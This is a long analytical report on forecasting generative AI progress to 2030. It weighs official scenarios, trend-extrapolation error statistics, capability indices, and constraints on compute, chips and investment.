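# Is Steady, Moderate Progress in Generative AI a Reasonable Baseline for 2030?

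## What "steady moderate progress" means and who assumes it

Generative AI is software that produces new content, such as text, computer code, images or video, in response to a request. ChatGPT, a chatbot that OpenAI released in 2022, made it familiar to the public. The systems have improved quickly since then, and anyone planning for 2030 has to assume how much more they will improve. A common assumption is steady, moderate progress, meaning that they keep improving at roughly the pace of the early and mid 2020s. An assumption used this way is a baseline forecast, which one adjusts when there are special reasons to expect more or less progress.

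### Models, training compute and benchmarks

A generative AI system is built around a model, a large network of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Developers train the model on examples rather than writing its rules by hand, and a training procedure adjusts the connections when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, divides this work into stages. In pre-training, the model processes up to trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the result, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. Since late 2024, much of the improvement has come from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

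A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs have probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and training compute for the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year. Bengio and colleagues estimate the computing cost of one frontier run at about $500 million.

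Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One of them, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions from 57 school and university subjects. Leading models score over 90% on it, so it is close to saturation, the point at which scores are so high that they no longer distinguish between models. High scores can also overstate a model's ability. Some models may have seen the test questions during training, and a system that does well in a controlled test can fail on an ordinary website because an advertisement pops up.

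### Three readings of the baseline

The steady-progress baseline is the assumption that AI capabilities will improve until 2030 at the average rate of a chosen past period. This definition leaves open how to measure improvement, and the forecast depends heavily on which measure is used.

"Steady" progress can fairly mean either equal yearly gains or a constant percentage rate of growth, so the same observations can lead to very different forecasts. Suppose a model can finish programming jobs that take a skilled person one hour, and a year later its successor can finish two-hour jobs. If the gain is one hour every year, models can finish six-hour jobs five years after the start, which is most of a working day. If the gain is 100% every year, they can finish 32-hour jobs, which is most of a working week.

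Test scores differ because they have a ceiling. If a score rises from 40% to 50% in one year, equal gains would bring it to 90% by the end of the fifth year, while constant growth of 25% a year would bring it to an impossible 122%. People therefore tend to apply the percentage reading to quantities without an upper limit, such as training compute or task length, and the equal-gains reading to scores. Both readings can describe the same history, because on a scale where each doubling counts as one point, the 32-hour model has gained one point a year.

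Many people use "moderate progress" to mean the middle option in a set of scenarios, between a disappointing future and a dramatic one, rather than a specific rate of progress. For example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated forecasting survey, gives its experts slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. The middle option depends on what the designers placed at either end, and the official scenarios for 2030 have widely different endpoints.

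### Whether the record since 2020 was moderate

OpenAI released GPT-3, the first of the very large language models, in 2020. By then, AI systems had slightly exceeded the human baseline on tests of reading comprehension and language understanding, according to data in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The reading test only required a system to find the right answer in a short Wikipedia paragraph. In software, the best systems of 2019 could complete only tasks that take an expert a few seconds.

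By 2023 the frontier model was GPT-4, which accepted images as well as text. GO-Science described that year's models as having limited abilities in planning, reasoning and mathematics. Auto-GPT, a program built by enthusiasts, let GPT-4 break a goal into sub-tasks and pursue them unaided, but users found it often got stuck in a loop of questions and answers. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) points out that the models of 2023 scored only slightly better than chance on a benchmark of PhD-level science questions. By 2025 the best models outscored human experts on it, and others had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

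GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) has the best official summary of AI capabilities in early 2026. In March 2024, frontier models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, succeeding about half the time. By February 2026, they could complete 12-hour tasks at the same success rate, a 180-fold increase in task length in 23 months. GO-Science adds that the measure covers one kind of task at partial reliability and does not imply the same autonomy in other work.

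"Moderate" is a poor description of recent progress in text, code and mathematics, where anyone who forecasts moderate gains to 2030 is forecasting a slowdown. That forecast may turn out to be right, but the past trend does not support it, so it needs a separate argument. The word fits some neighbouring fields better. The time a Tesla can drive without human intervention has doubled about every 20 months, or grown roughly 50% a year, and in late 2025 robots still could not do useful housework.

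### The OECD's four scenarios

The paper by Hobbs and colleagues is the fullest official attempt to spell out the options. It is a working paper of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries. It appeared in February 2026 and uses evidence up to October 2025. The team reviewed the literature, interviewed nine experts, and extended a line fitted to past data into the future to attach numbers to four scenarios. The numbers are based on one family of measurements, the length of tasks that AI completes half the time.

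| Scenario | Rule for task length after 2025 | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 length | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | 24 days | Moore's law for computer chips |
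| Progress accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster than the last | More than a month | Cost of DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

"Steady, moderate progress" could mean either of the table's two inner rows, since "progress continues" is steady and "progress slows" is moderate. Their values for 2030 differ by a factor of twelve. The gap is also larger in working time than it looks. The paper's "days" appear to last 24 hours, since it converts double its starting value of 741 minutes for science questions to one day. If so, 24 days is 576 hours of skilled labour, or 72 eight-hour working days.

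In the "slows" scenario, the AI of 2030 is a useful assistant. It handles jobs that would take a person hours or days, provided that someone defines the job, supplies the context and reviews the important decisions. It answers expert questions reliably on most subjects but learns little from its own experience, and robots remain mostly in controlled places such as warehouses and laboratories. In the "continues" scenario, people set the direction and the limits, and the AI carries out digital projects that would take a professional about a month. It still lacks full continual learning, the ability to keep acquiring skills during use, but large working memories, databases of key facts and regular retraining make up for much of this.

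The paper also scores each future on the OECD's nine capability indicators, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on every indicator. Under "slows", only language reaches 4 by 2030, and physical manipulation and robotic intelligence stay at 2. Under "continues", six of the nine reach 4, including problem solving, creativity and vision, while social interaction and the two physical indicators are at 3.

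Hobbs and colleagues don't assign probabilities to the four scenarios, which range from a plateau near the level of 2025 to systems that broadly surpass people. They judge the evidence too thin to rule any of them out. The nine experts leaned towards the middle two, expecting performance in 2030 to match "slows" or "continues". They held that view with low confidence, and some also found the accelerating scenario plausible.

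The paper's software projection, which has an October 2025 cut-off, was already too low when the paper was published in February 2026. It starts from 137 minutes, and none of the paper's four rules produces more than one doubling by February, so even the accelerating path was still below five hours. GO-Science gives a figure of 12 hours for the same month. A few months of data on one measure cannot show which path the rest of the decade will follow, but they do show that a plateau at four hours, the software figure for "progress stalls", was out of date when the paper came out.

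The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) reproduces the four scenarios and likewise finds little expert agreement on which is most likely. It also projects that, if capabilities keep improving at the current rate, by 2030 AI will complete well-scoped software jobs that take engineers several days. This is more cautious than the OECD's 24 days mainly because it requires an 80% success rate instead of 50%. The report notes that even 80% is probably too low for many professions to let a system work alone.

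The agreement between these official documents is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the same people contributed to them. Seven of the nine experts the OECD interviewed also worked on the *International AI Safety Report*, Yoshua Bengio as its chair and the other six as senior advisers. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author at the OECD, was among the outside experts who advised on or reviewed the British scenarios of June 2026.

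### The British scenarios of 2023 and 2026

GO-Science published five scenarios in June 2026 that follow three paths for AI capabilities. In "Slow Burn" and "Open Frontier", progress slows, and by 2030 AI outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks. In "Augmented Growth" and "Transformation Economy", progress continues on current trends, and AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

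Progress continues in all five scenarios. Even the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, represents systems substantially more capable than those of 2026, and in both slow scenarios progress slows only after 2028. In "Slow Burn", it slows because of shortages of computing power and specialised data and the limits of current model designs. In "Open Frontier", it slows because a geopolitical conflict disrupts the supply of chips. In both, AI still writes nearly all code by 2030.

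A steady-progress baseline would sit on the middle path, which still assumes very capable AI that can automate most of what a remote worker does and complete tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. The two scenarios on this path share a capability score of 3 but differ in their effects on employment. In one, people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment holds steady. In the other, firms replace staff quickly and unemployment rises to the level of a recession. Planners who agree on the capability baseline could therefore still prepare for very different labour markets.

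At least one ministry has assumed continued progress in its own planning. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios, it took high AI capability as a fixed assumption and used only the three scenarios on the middle and upper paths.

An earlier set of scenarios allows a partial check because it also targets 2030. GO-Science drew it up in 2023, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, with help from more than 70 experts. The low end of its capability scale was "Gradual improvement in generative AI and other specific tasks", with systems that respond when called upon, work under human oversight, and do not improve themselves. The high end was an early form of artificial general intelligence that could set its own goals and act without human input, including in the physical world. Many people would now call gradual improvement the moderate case, but it was the lowest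 level in this range. In the scenario at that level, called "AI Disappoints", investors had moved on to look for the next big development.

AI had already passed that floor by 2026, four years early. One question in the 2023 study was whether truly autonomous AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps without supervision, would exist by 2030. In June 2026 GO-Science wrote that AI systems "already operate with high autonomy" and surpass experts in certain domains. Investors had not lost interest either, and capital spending by the largest technology firms more than doubled between 2023 and 2025. The high end was still some way off, especially in the physical world, where robots still had trouble with unfamiliar objects and unexpected events.

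The 2023 range included what happened, but it ran from question-and-answer machines to general intelligence, so almost any outcome would have fallen within it. The revision is more informative. GO-Science replaced "AI Disappoints" with "Slow Burn" because it now considers AI unlikely to disappoint conclusively. A capability score of 1, which meant call-and-response systems in the 2023 set, means teams of agents that plan, delegate and check one another's work in the 2026 set. Anyone who had used the bottom or middle of the official range as a baseline would have had to raise it after three years.

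### What scenarios can and cannot show

Scenarios help a department work out consequences, because they turn a vague expectation such as "continued progress" into a description that others can dispute, and can be used to test whether a policy would survive in several different futures. Both sets of official scenarios have this purpose. The OECD presents its four scenarios as "a baseline for analysing future developments", and the foreword to the 2026 British set expresses hope for "a shared baseline" across government. In both cases, "baseline" means the whole set of scenarios, used as a common starting point for discussion, and neither set includes a baseline forecast.

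The way teams select scenarios also prevents anyone from inferring how likely each one is. In 2023 GO-Science began with 32 combinations of extreme outcomes, removed the incoherent ones, and had experts vote on the remaining 13 to choose five that were diverse and interesting. It deliberately left out largely favourable futures because the set was meant to stress-test policies, and it assumed no new action by the British government. Two of the five scenarios had the top capability score, but this doesn't show how likely such a future is. A scenario in the middle of the set isn't more probable than its neighbours because of its position, since adding another scenario at the top would shift the middle upward without any change in the world.

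The numbers inside a scenario can be just as much a matter of choice. In their accelerating scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assume that each doubling comes 10% faster than the last, a figure they call "relatively arbitrary". They show that with a 30% speed-up, AI would reach the capabilities of that scenario in 2027. With a 3% speed-up it would reach them in 2034, and with none, on a plain exponential trend, in 2037.

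## How far ahead a past trend can be trusted

The OECD projected its task lengths for 2030 by trend extrapolation, which means extending a line fitted to past data. Forecasters often start with this method because it needs no theory of why a technology improves and because they can test it on old data. The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of advanced AI, judges in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that quantitative extrapolation has a better historical record than intuition alone.

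Expert opinion is the usual alternative to extrapolating a trend, and it can be badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, note that for several decades forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three. But one popular argument against trusting AI experts' forecasts is unsound. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reported in 2012 that experts' predictions of when human-level AI would arrive were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agree.

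Extending a past trend assumes that the causes of past improvement will persist. In an extreme example from the AI Futures Project, the revenue of frontier AI companies was about $20 billion in late 2025 and growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, it would pass half of today's world output in less than six years. The group gives this projection some weight because AI could in principle do any job, but concedes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off.

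A trend can continue partly because people believe in it. Chip makers planned around Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, and Gordon Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest that AI forecasts also affect funding and hiring. Such a trend may last longer than engineering alone would allow, but it depends on companies continuing to pay for it.

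Extrapolation also assumes that the measure keeps its meaning. Television sets were better in 1990 than in 1950, so the fall in their price understates the progress. Benchmarks tend to overstate it. Once a test becomes a target, developers can raise the score without improving the ability it is meant to measure, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU questions 57% of the time, which suggests that it may have seen the test during training.

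### The random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond studied how quickly extrapolation loses accuracy. They started from a general form of Moore's law, in which the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year, so the logarithm of the cost follows a straight line. The same mathematics applies to a rising quantity, such as the length of the tasks AI can complete.

Real data scatter around the line, and the forecast depends on what one assumes about the scatter. In an ordinary regression, a good year is a temporary departure, and the next value should fall back towards the line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, in which every surprise is permanent:

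y<sub>t</sub> = y<sub>t−1</sub> + μ + n<sub>t</sub>

Here y<sub>t</sub> is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n<sub>t</sub> is a random shock with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If a new method suddenly lowers the cost, the next forecast starts from the lower cost.

Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes and wants to predict τ years ahead. The best estimate of the drift, μ̂, is the total change over the record divided by m, so it depends only on the first and last observations. The forecast is the latest value plus τμ̂. The true outcome will be the latest value plus τμ plus τ new shocks. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

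error = τ(μ − μ̂) + n<sub>t+1</sub> + … + n<sub>t+τ</sub>

The new shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τσ². The estimated drift is an average of m independent changes and has a variance of σ²/m. Multiplying it by τ multiplies the variance by τ², which gives τ²σ²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the total is

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

A forecaster in 2026 whose record starts in 2020 has six yearly changes (m = 6) and must forecast four years ahead to reach 2030 (τ = 4). The bracket is then 4 + 16/6, or about 6.7, and its square root gives a standard error of about 2.6σ. For a forecast one year ahead, the bracket is 1 + 1/6 and the standard error is about 1.1σ.

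Most of the four-year error would remain even with an infinitely long record, because the new shocks alone contribute 2σ. Uncertainty about the drift matters more as the forecast horizon lengthens. It contributes as much as the shocks when the horizon equals the length of the record, and more at longer horizons.

Measuring monthly instead of yearly does not make the estimate of the drift more precise. It multiplies both m and τ by twelve and divides the variance of each step by twelve, which leaves the result unchanged. Only more years of data reduce that part of the error.

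### The test on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, ranging from transistors and solar panels to polyester fibre and Japanese beer. For each one, they went back to every possible past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes, and forecast the cost in every later year on record. This produced 8,212 forecasts, and they used the 6,391 that looked no more than 20 years ahead.

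The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice the predicted size. Shocks tended to persist, so a better-than-average year often followed another. Farmer and Lafond accounted for this by including 0.63 of the previous year's shock in each year's change, the value that best matched the observed errors. In the example of six past changes and a four-year forecast, this correction raises the standard error from 2.6σ to about 3.3σ.

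Forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 yearly changes, the most used in the main comparison. This counts against fitting a line only to the latest few years. The technologies' trends sometimes changed, and the measured errors include those changes. Forecasts showed little sign of bias up to 11 years ahead, but at longer horizons progress tended to be somewhat slower than forecast.

Even a long record leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly changes in solar module prices up to 2013, with an average fall of about 10% a year. They expected prices to keep falling, but still gave a roughly 5% chance that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

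The test probably makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear power, which became more expensive. They decided which to remove using each technology's full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their results are therefore a better guide to how progress varies in a technology that keeps improving than to the chance that improvement stops. The results also concern costs, which are easier to compare over time than a machine's abilities.

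Forecasts that use production data have the same problem. Wright's law predicts costs from the cumulative number of units made instead of the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares the two methods and finds that in the vast majority of cases their errors are in the same direction and of similar size, so the two forecasts may agree and both be wrong.

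### The short record of AI

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks to estimate a single capability score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The current series begins in 2023. Measured from March to March, the best score rose by 0.3 points in the first year, 16.2 in the second and 15.9 in the third. Three yearly changes are too few for Farmer and Lafond's formula, which requires at least four when σ is estimated from the data. With three, the expected squared error is infinite.

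Because the record is so short, the estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the starting date. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score rose by an average of 11.2 points a year. Starting instead from Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, gives 15.8 points a year. Both rates could be called steady progress, but if they continued, the two projections would be about 16 points apart by the beginning of 2030. That is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and o1, an early reasoning model that OpenAI released in December 2024.

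A change in training method explains much of the difference. Epoch AI fits one line to the leading models without reasoning training, which gained about 6 points a year, and another to the leading reasoning models, which gained about 14. The first line ends in February 2025, when its 90% prediction interval was only about five points on either side. Extended to June 2026, that line reaches about 144, but the best actual score was 162.5. In little more than 15 months, the older trend had fallen behind by about three years of progress at its own rate.

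Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds a similar break in three of the four measures it examines, mainly in mathematics and programming. A random walk can accommodate a sudden jump, since the next forecast starts from the new level. A lasting change in the drift is harder to accommodate because the slower early years still lower the average. Discarding those years makes the forecast reflect the new rate sooner, but leaves even less data to base it on.

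The new rate may not last either. Ge, Bastani and Bastani propose in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that overall ability is the product of two components, the basic model and its reasoning. Each follows an S-curve, growing quickly and then levelling off. A succession of these curves can look like one exponential trend as long as new methods arrive before the current curve levels off. On this account, extending the trend to 2030 means assuming further inventions as valuable as reasoning training.

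The paper's evidence for an approaching plateau is weak. It fits an S-curve to the lengths of tasks that 15 frontier models can complete and places the turning point in June 2025, but it acknowledges that the data cannot rule out continued exponential growth. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, replied that models released on the day the paper appeared were still on the exponential trend. This weakness doesn't affect the general point about successive methods, which doesn't depend on when the current curve bends.

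Farmer and Lafond's data can also be used to estimate roughly how large σ might be for AI. Technologies that improved faster were less predictable, with σ equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in logarithms. If task length doubles every seven months, this rule gives a σ of about 0.92. The standard error of a four-year forecast is then a factor of about 11 in either direction, nearly as large as the twelvefold gap between the OECD's "slows" and "continues" scenarios. The calculation is only illustrative, because the rule describes costs and task length has grown faster than anything in the sample. AI's real σ may well be smaller, but there are too few yearly changes to establish that.

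### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

A trend line also can't be used to predict when AI will first succeed at a task if every model so far has scored zero, because the line is flat. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, written for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) accepts that extrapolation is often the more reliable method for tasks that AI can already do with some minimal competence, but he expects it to severely underestimate progress on tasks that AI cannot do or does very poorly.

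His evidence is a series of forecasts that judged AI's limits by what it could do at the time. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, who studied which jobs computers might take over, wrote that a computer's abilities depend on a programmer specifying rules for every contingency. Models that learn from examples soon made this obsolete. Later in the decade, before generative AI arrived, economists described AI as a technology for cheap prediction. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, did not include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics.

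Erdil sees the same mistake in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took about 20% of tasks as exposed to language models, assumed that automating 23% of those would be profitable, and assumed a cost saving of about 15% on each. Multiplying the three gives 0.7%. Erdil considers the estimate reasonable for a better version of existing language models, but he objects to holding the list of tasks fixed for a decade in which AI will probably learn to do many others.

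The examples show that a list of present abilities is a poor guide to future ones. They are weaker evidence against extrapolating trends, because Frey and Osborne, the prediction economists and Ng were describing the kind of work that suited AI, not extending a measured rate. Erdil also chose cases in which new abilities did appear. Household robots are a counterexample, since anyone who predicted in 2020 that their performance would stay near zero would have been right for the next five years.

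Extrapolation can also fail on tasks that models can already partly do. The models of 2023 could do some programming and mathematics, and reasoning models broke the trend in both fields. Erdil's distinction still helps in choosing a method, since a measured slope is better than none, but there is a risk of a break whether or not models already have some competence.

For tasks with no past trend to extrapolate, Erdil proposes reasoning from first principles, with the human brain as proof of what is possible. He estimates that the brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>24</sup> over the billion seconds of a person's first 30 years. Frontier training runs have already passed that total. On this view, AI still lacks a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution produced one using at most 10<sup>45</sup> operations, while AI developers have so far used somewhere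 between 10<sup>26</sup> and 10<sup>30</sup>.

Erdil assumes the discovery is equally likely at each tenfold increase in between. From 10<sup>30</sup>, 15 such increases remain, and he expects about three by the end of the decade, which gives a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues the true figure should be significantly higher because developers can trade one use of computing for another. The result depends heavily on the upper limit. If evolution's search had needed only 10<sup>40</sup> operations, the same calculation would give 30%.

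Forecasts of this type have a poor record. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a 2021 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls them a trick that never works. Yudkowsky opens with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who he says predicted in a 1988 book that human-level AI would arrive around 2010. That reading is disputed because the passage usually cited gives a date for sufficiently powerful hardware, not for the AI itself. In 1999, the inventor Ray Kurzweil used a similar comparison with the brain and arrived at 2029.

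In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed attempt. She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI able to transform society, and how soon developers could afford it. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on her report, she gave such an AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. A later essay, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), judges the 2052 date about 20 years too late but credits her with foreseeing that growth in computing would drive progress.

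Most of the error came from the forecast growth of effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of its use. Cotra's estimates implied that it would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew about 10.7-fold, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years. She had assumed that better algorithms would raise efficiency by about 30% a year, but the real gain was nearer 200%. Her main source for that assumption was a trend fitted to six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, so the weakest part of her first-principles forecast was an extrapolation from a short record.

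## Whether compute, money, power and data can keep growing to 2030

Cotra's forecast failed mainly because effective compute grew much faster than she expected. A forecast for 2030 could instead fail by assuming more growth than chip factories, power companies and investors can provide. Extrapolating past scores would not reveal such a limit, so we need to examine the inputs separately.

### Why steady gains need multiplying inputs

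A scaling law is a regularity in how a model's errors fall as developers make it larger and train it on more data. The usual measure of error is the loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the word that actually comes next in a text. The standard formula is

L(N, D) = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from too small a model, and the third is the error from too little data. Researchers estimate the constants by training many models of different sizes. In 2022, a team at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and estimated α at about 0.34 and β at about 0.28.

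With both exponents rounded to one third, halving the second term takes eight times as many parameters, since the cube root of 8 is 2, and halving the third takes eight times as much data. Training compute is proportional to parameters multiplied by data, so each halving of both terms takes 64 times as much compute. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year achieves each halving in about two and a half years. If the developer instead added the same amount of compute every year, the second halving would take 64 times as long as the first. A steady rate of improvement therefore needs inputs that grow by a constant multiple.

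The loss measures only prediction, and its relation to useful abilities is looser. *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a review of the prospects for artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, updated in October 2026, compares compute directly with benchmark scores and finds a similar pattern. According to Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, each tenfold increase in training compute has recently come with a gain of about 14 percentage points on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions. But compute accounts for less than half of the variation in GPQA scores between models, so methods and data also matter a great deal.

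### The projection to 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP

*AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, is the most thorough projection of compute, money, power and data. Epoch AI extended each recent trend to 2030 and then looked for anything likely to break it.

| Input | Growth a year | Where the trend leads by 2030 | Epoch AI's view of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest models | 4–5× | About 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | Depends on the other inputs |
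| Cost of training a frontier model | 2.5× | Billions of dollars per model | The largest uncertainty |
| Text used in training | 2.7× | Public human-written text may run out | Synthetic data, images and video can fill the gap |
| Power for the largest training run | 2.1× | About 10 gigawatts | Difficult, but developers can spread a run over several sites |
| Installed AI computing capacity | 2.3× | About 64 times the 2025 level | No clear obstacle before 2030 |

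The largest computing cluster of 2020 would have needed more than 3,000 years to perform 10<sup>29</sup> operations. *What will AI look like in 2030?*, Epoch AI's summary of the same work, says that a cluster able to perform that many in a normal training run would cost over $100 billion. Epoch AI concedes that these outcomes are extreme but finds no argument for an earlier slowdown compelling.

Reaching 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP by 2030 requires slower growth than the table suggests. The largest training run that Epoch AI lists, for the Grok 4 model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Reaching 10<sup>29</sup> would take a 200-fold increase. At fivefold growth a year, that would happen before the end of 2028. To get there by the beginning of 2030, compute only has to grow about 3.2-fold a year.

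The international safety review that Yoshua Bengio chairs reaches almost the same conclusion. It reports forecasts that the compute used to train the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. That is about 3.3-fold a year over four years, or about 2.6-fold a year over five. A 125-fold increase on Grok 4 would give roughly 6 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The review also notes that continuing the recent trend would mean a 3,000-fold increase. The growth that looks feasible is therefore slower than the fivefold annual growth behind the progress of the early 2020s.

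### Chips

The largest training runs have grown faster than the world's stock of AI chips. In *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Emberson estimates that total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, faster than the 2.3-fold in the 2025 projection. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If sales keep growing at that rate, growth in the total stock will gradually slow towards it.

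Training runs can outgrow the installed stock of AI compute only by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that a single frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of installed capacity while it was under way. If the largest run grows fivefold a year and the stock 2.5-fold, that share doubles every year and reaches 80% in 2030. No company could assemble that much. OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute for all purposes at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If the largest run instead grew 3.2-fold a year, its share would be about 9% in 2030, which is demanding but possible. Longer runs would slightly reduce the share needed, but a run that goes on too long is overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods.

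The supply of new chips is also limited. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes all the leading AI chips. Until recently, most of its advanced capacity went to mobile phones, so AI chip production could grow by taking over that capacity. According to 80,000 Hours, AI now uses around half of it, and after one more doubling, growth will depend on how fast TSMC can build factories. Those factories need lithography machines, which print the circuits and which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Even at full output, ASML might support only 20% annual growth in chip production from 2029. Chips also improve by about 30% a year, so the compute available for AI would then grow by roughly 50% a year.

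TSMC is expanding, but cautiously. It plans to invest $60–64 billion in 2026, compared with about $150 billion over the previous five years, and expects AI demand to keep exceeding supply. It has also sent specialists to the United States to check whether the data centres due to receive its chips will be built and have electricity, according to ServerNews' *TSMC направляет «разведчиков» в США*, a Russian trade report. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also warns that several suppliers may be counting on the same orders from the same few customers.

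Training also competes for compute with inference, the running of finished models for users. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it, even though that capacity is growing quickly. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that inference capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw compute grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects developers to keep splitting their chips fairly evenly between training and inference, because a better-trained model needs less inference to reach the same quality. That reasoning holds for a company free to plan ahead, but one with impatient customers and large debts may prefer to sell the capacity now rather than use it for training.

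### Money

The cost of training is rising faster than the 2025 projection assumed. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the increase at 3.5-fold a year rather than 2.5-fold. Company spending has kept up so far, growing very quickly from a high base. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

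Another four years of 84% growth would bring that to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or 7–8% of today's world output. The companies plan to spend far less. Fitzgerald considers about $1 trillion likely for 2027. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports that Bank of America estimates $1.16 trillion for the large data-centre operators. If both figures cover roughly the same companies, growth in 2027 would be about 40–60%. That is still a very large increase, but training costs that triple every year would take a rapidly growing share of the spending.

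The companies are also running out of spare cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by 70% in a year to $62 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The four companies and the software company Oracle borrowed $218 billion by issuing bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

Investors became alarmed in the autumn. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its value on 29 October, its worst trading day ever. Amazon fell by about 7%. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the tech giants' combined loss after their earnings results at nearly $900 billion. AI spending was only part of the cause, because Google's search business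 had also slowed.

The fall has not yet reduced investment. Meta raised the bottom of its spending range for 2026 by $5 billion. Microsoft lowered its plan by the same amount, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and its finance chief said demand still exceeded supply. Smaller firms that rent out AI chips are more exposed. Shares in one, IREN, dropped 42% within a month, and the head of another, CoreWeave, said it would not pursue growth at any cost.

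If spending merely stopped rising, growth in AI's inputs would slow sharply. When yearly purchases of computing power grow 2.5-fold each year, the latest year's purchases make up 60% of everything installed. If companies then held purchases level, capacity would grow by 60% in the first year, 38% in the second and 27% in the third, even if they kept every old chip running. The effect on frontier models would lag because companies order clusters years ahead. In 2025 Epoch AI judged that spending plans already supported continued scaling until 2028, so a pause in 2027 would mostly affect the models of 2029 and 2030.

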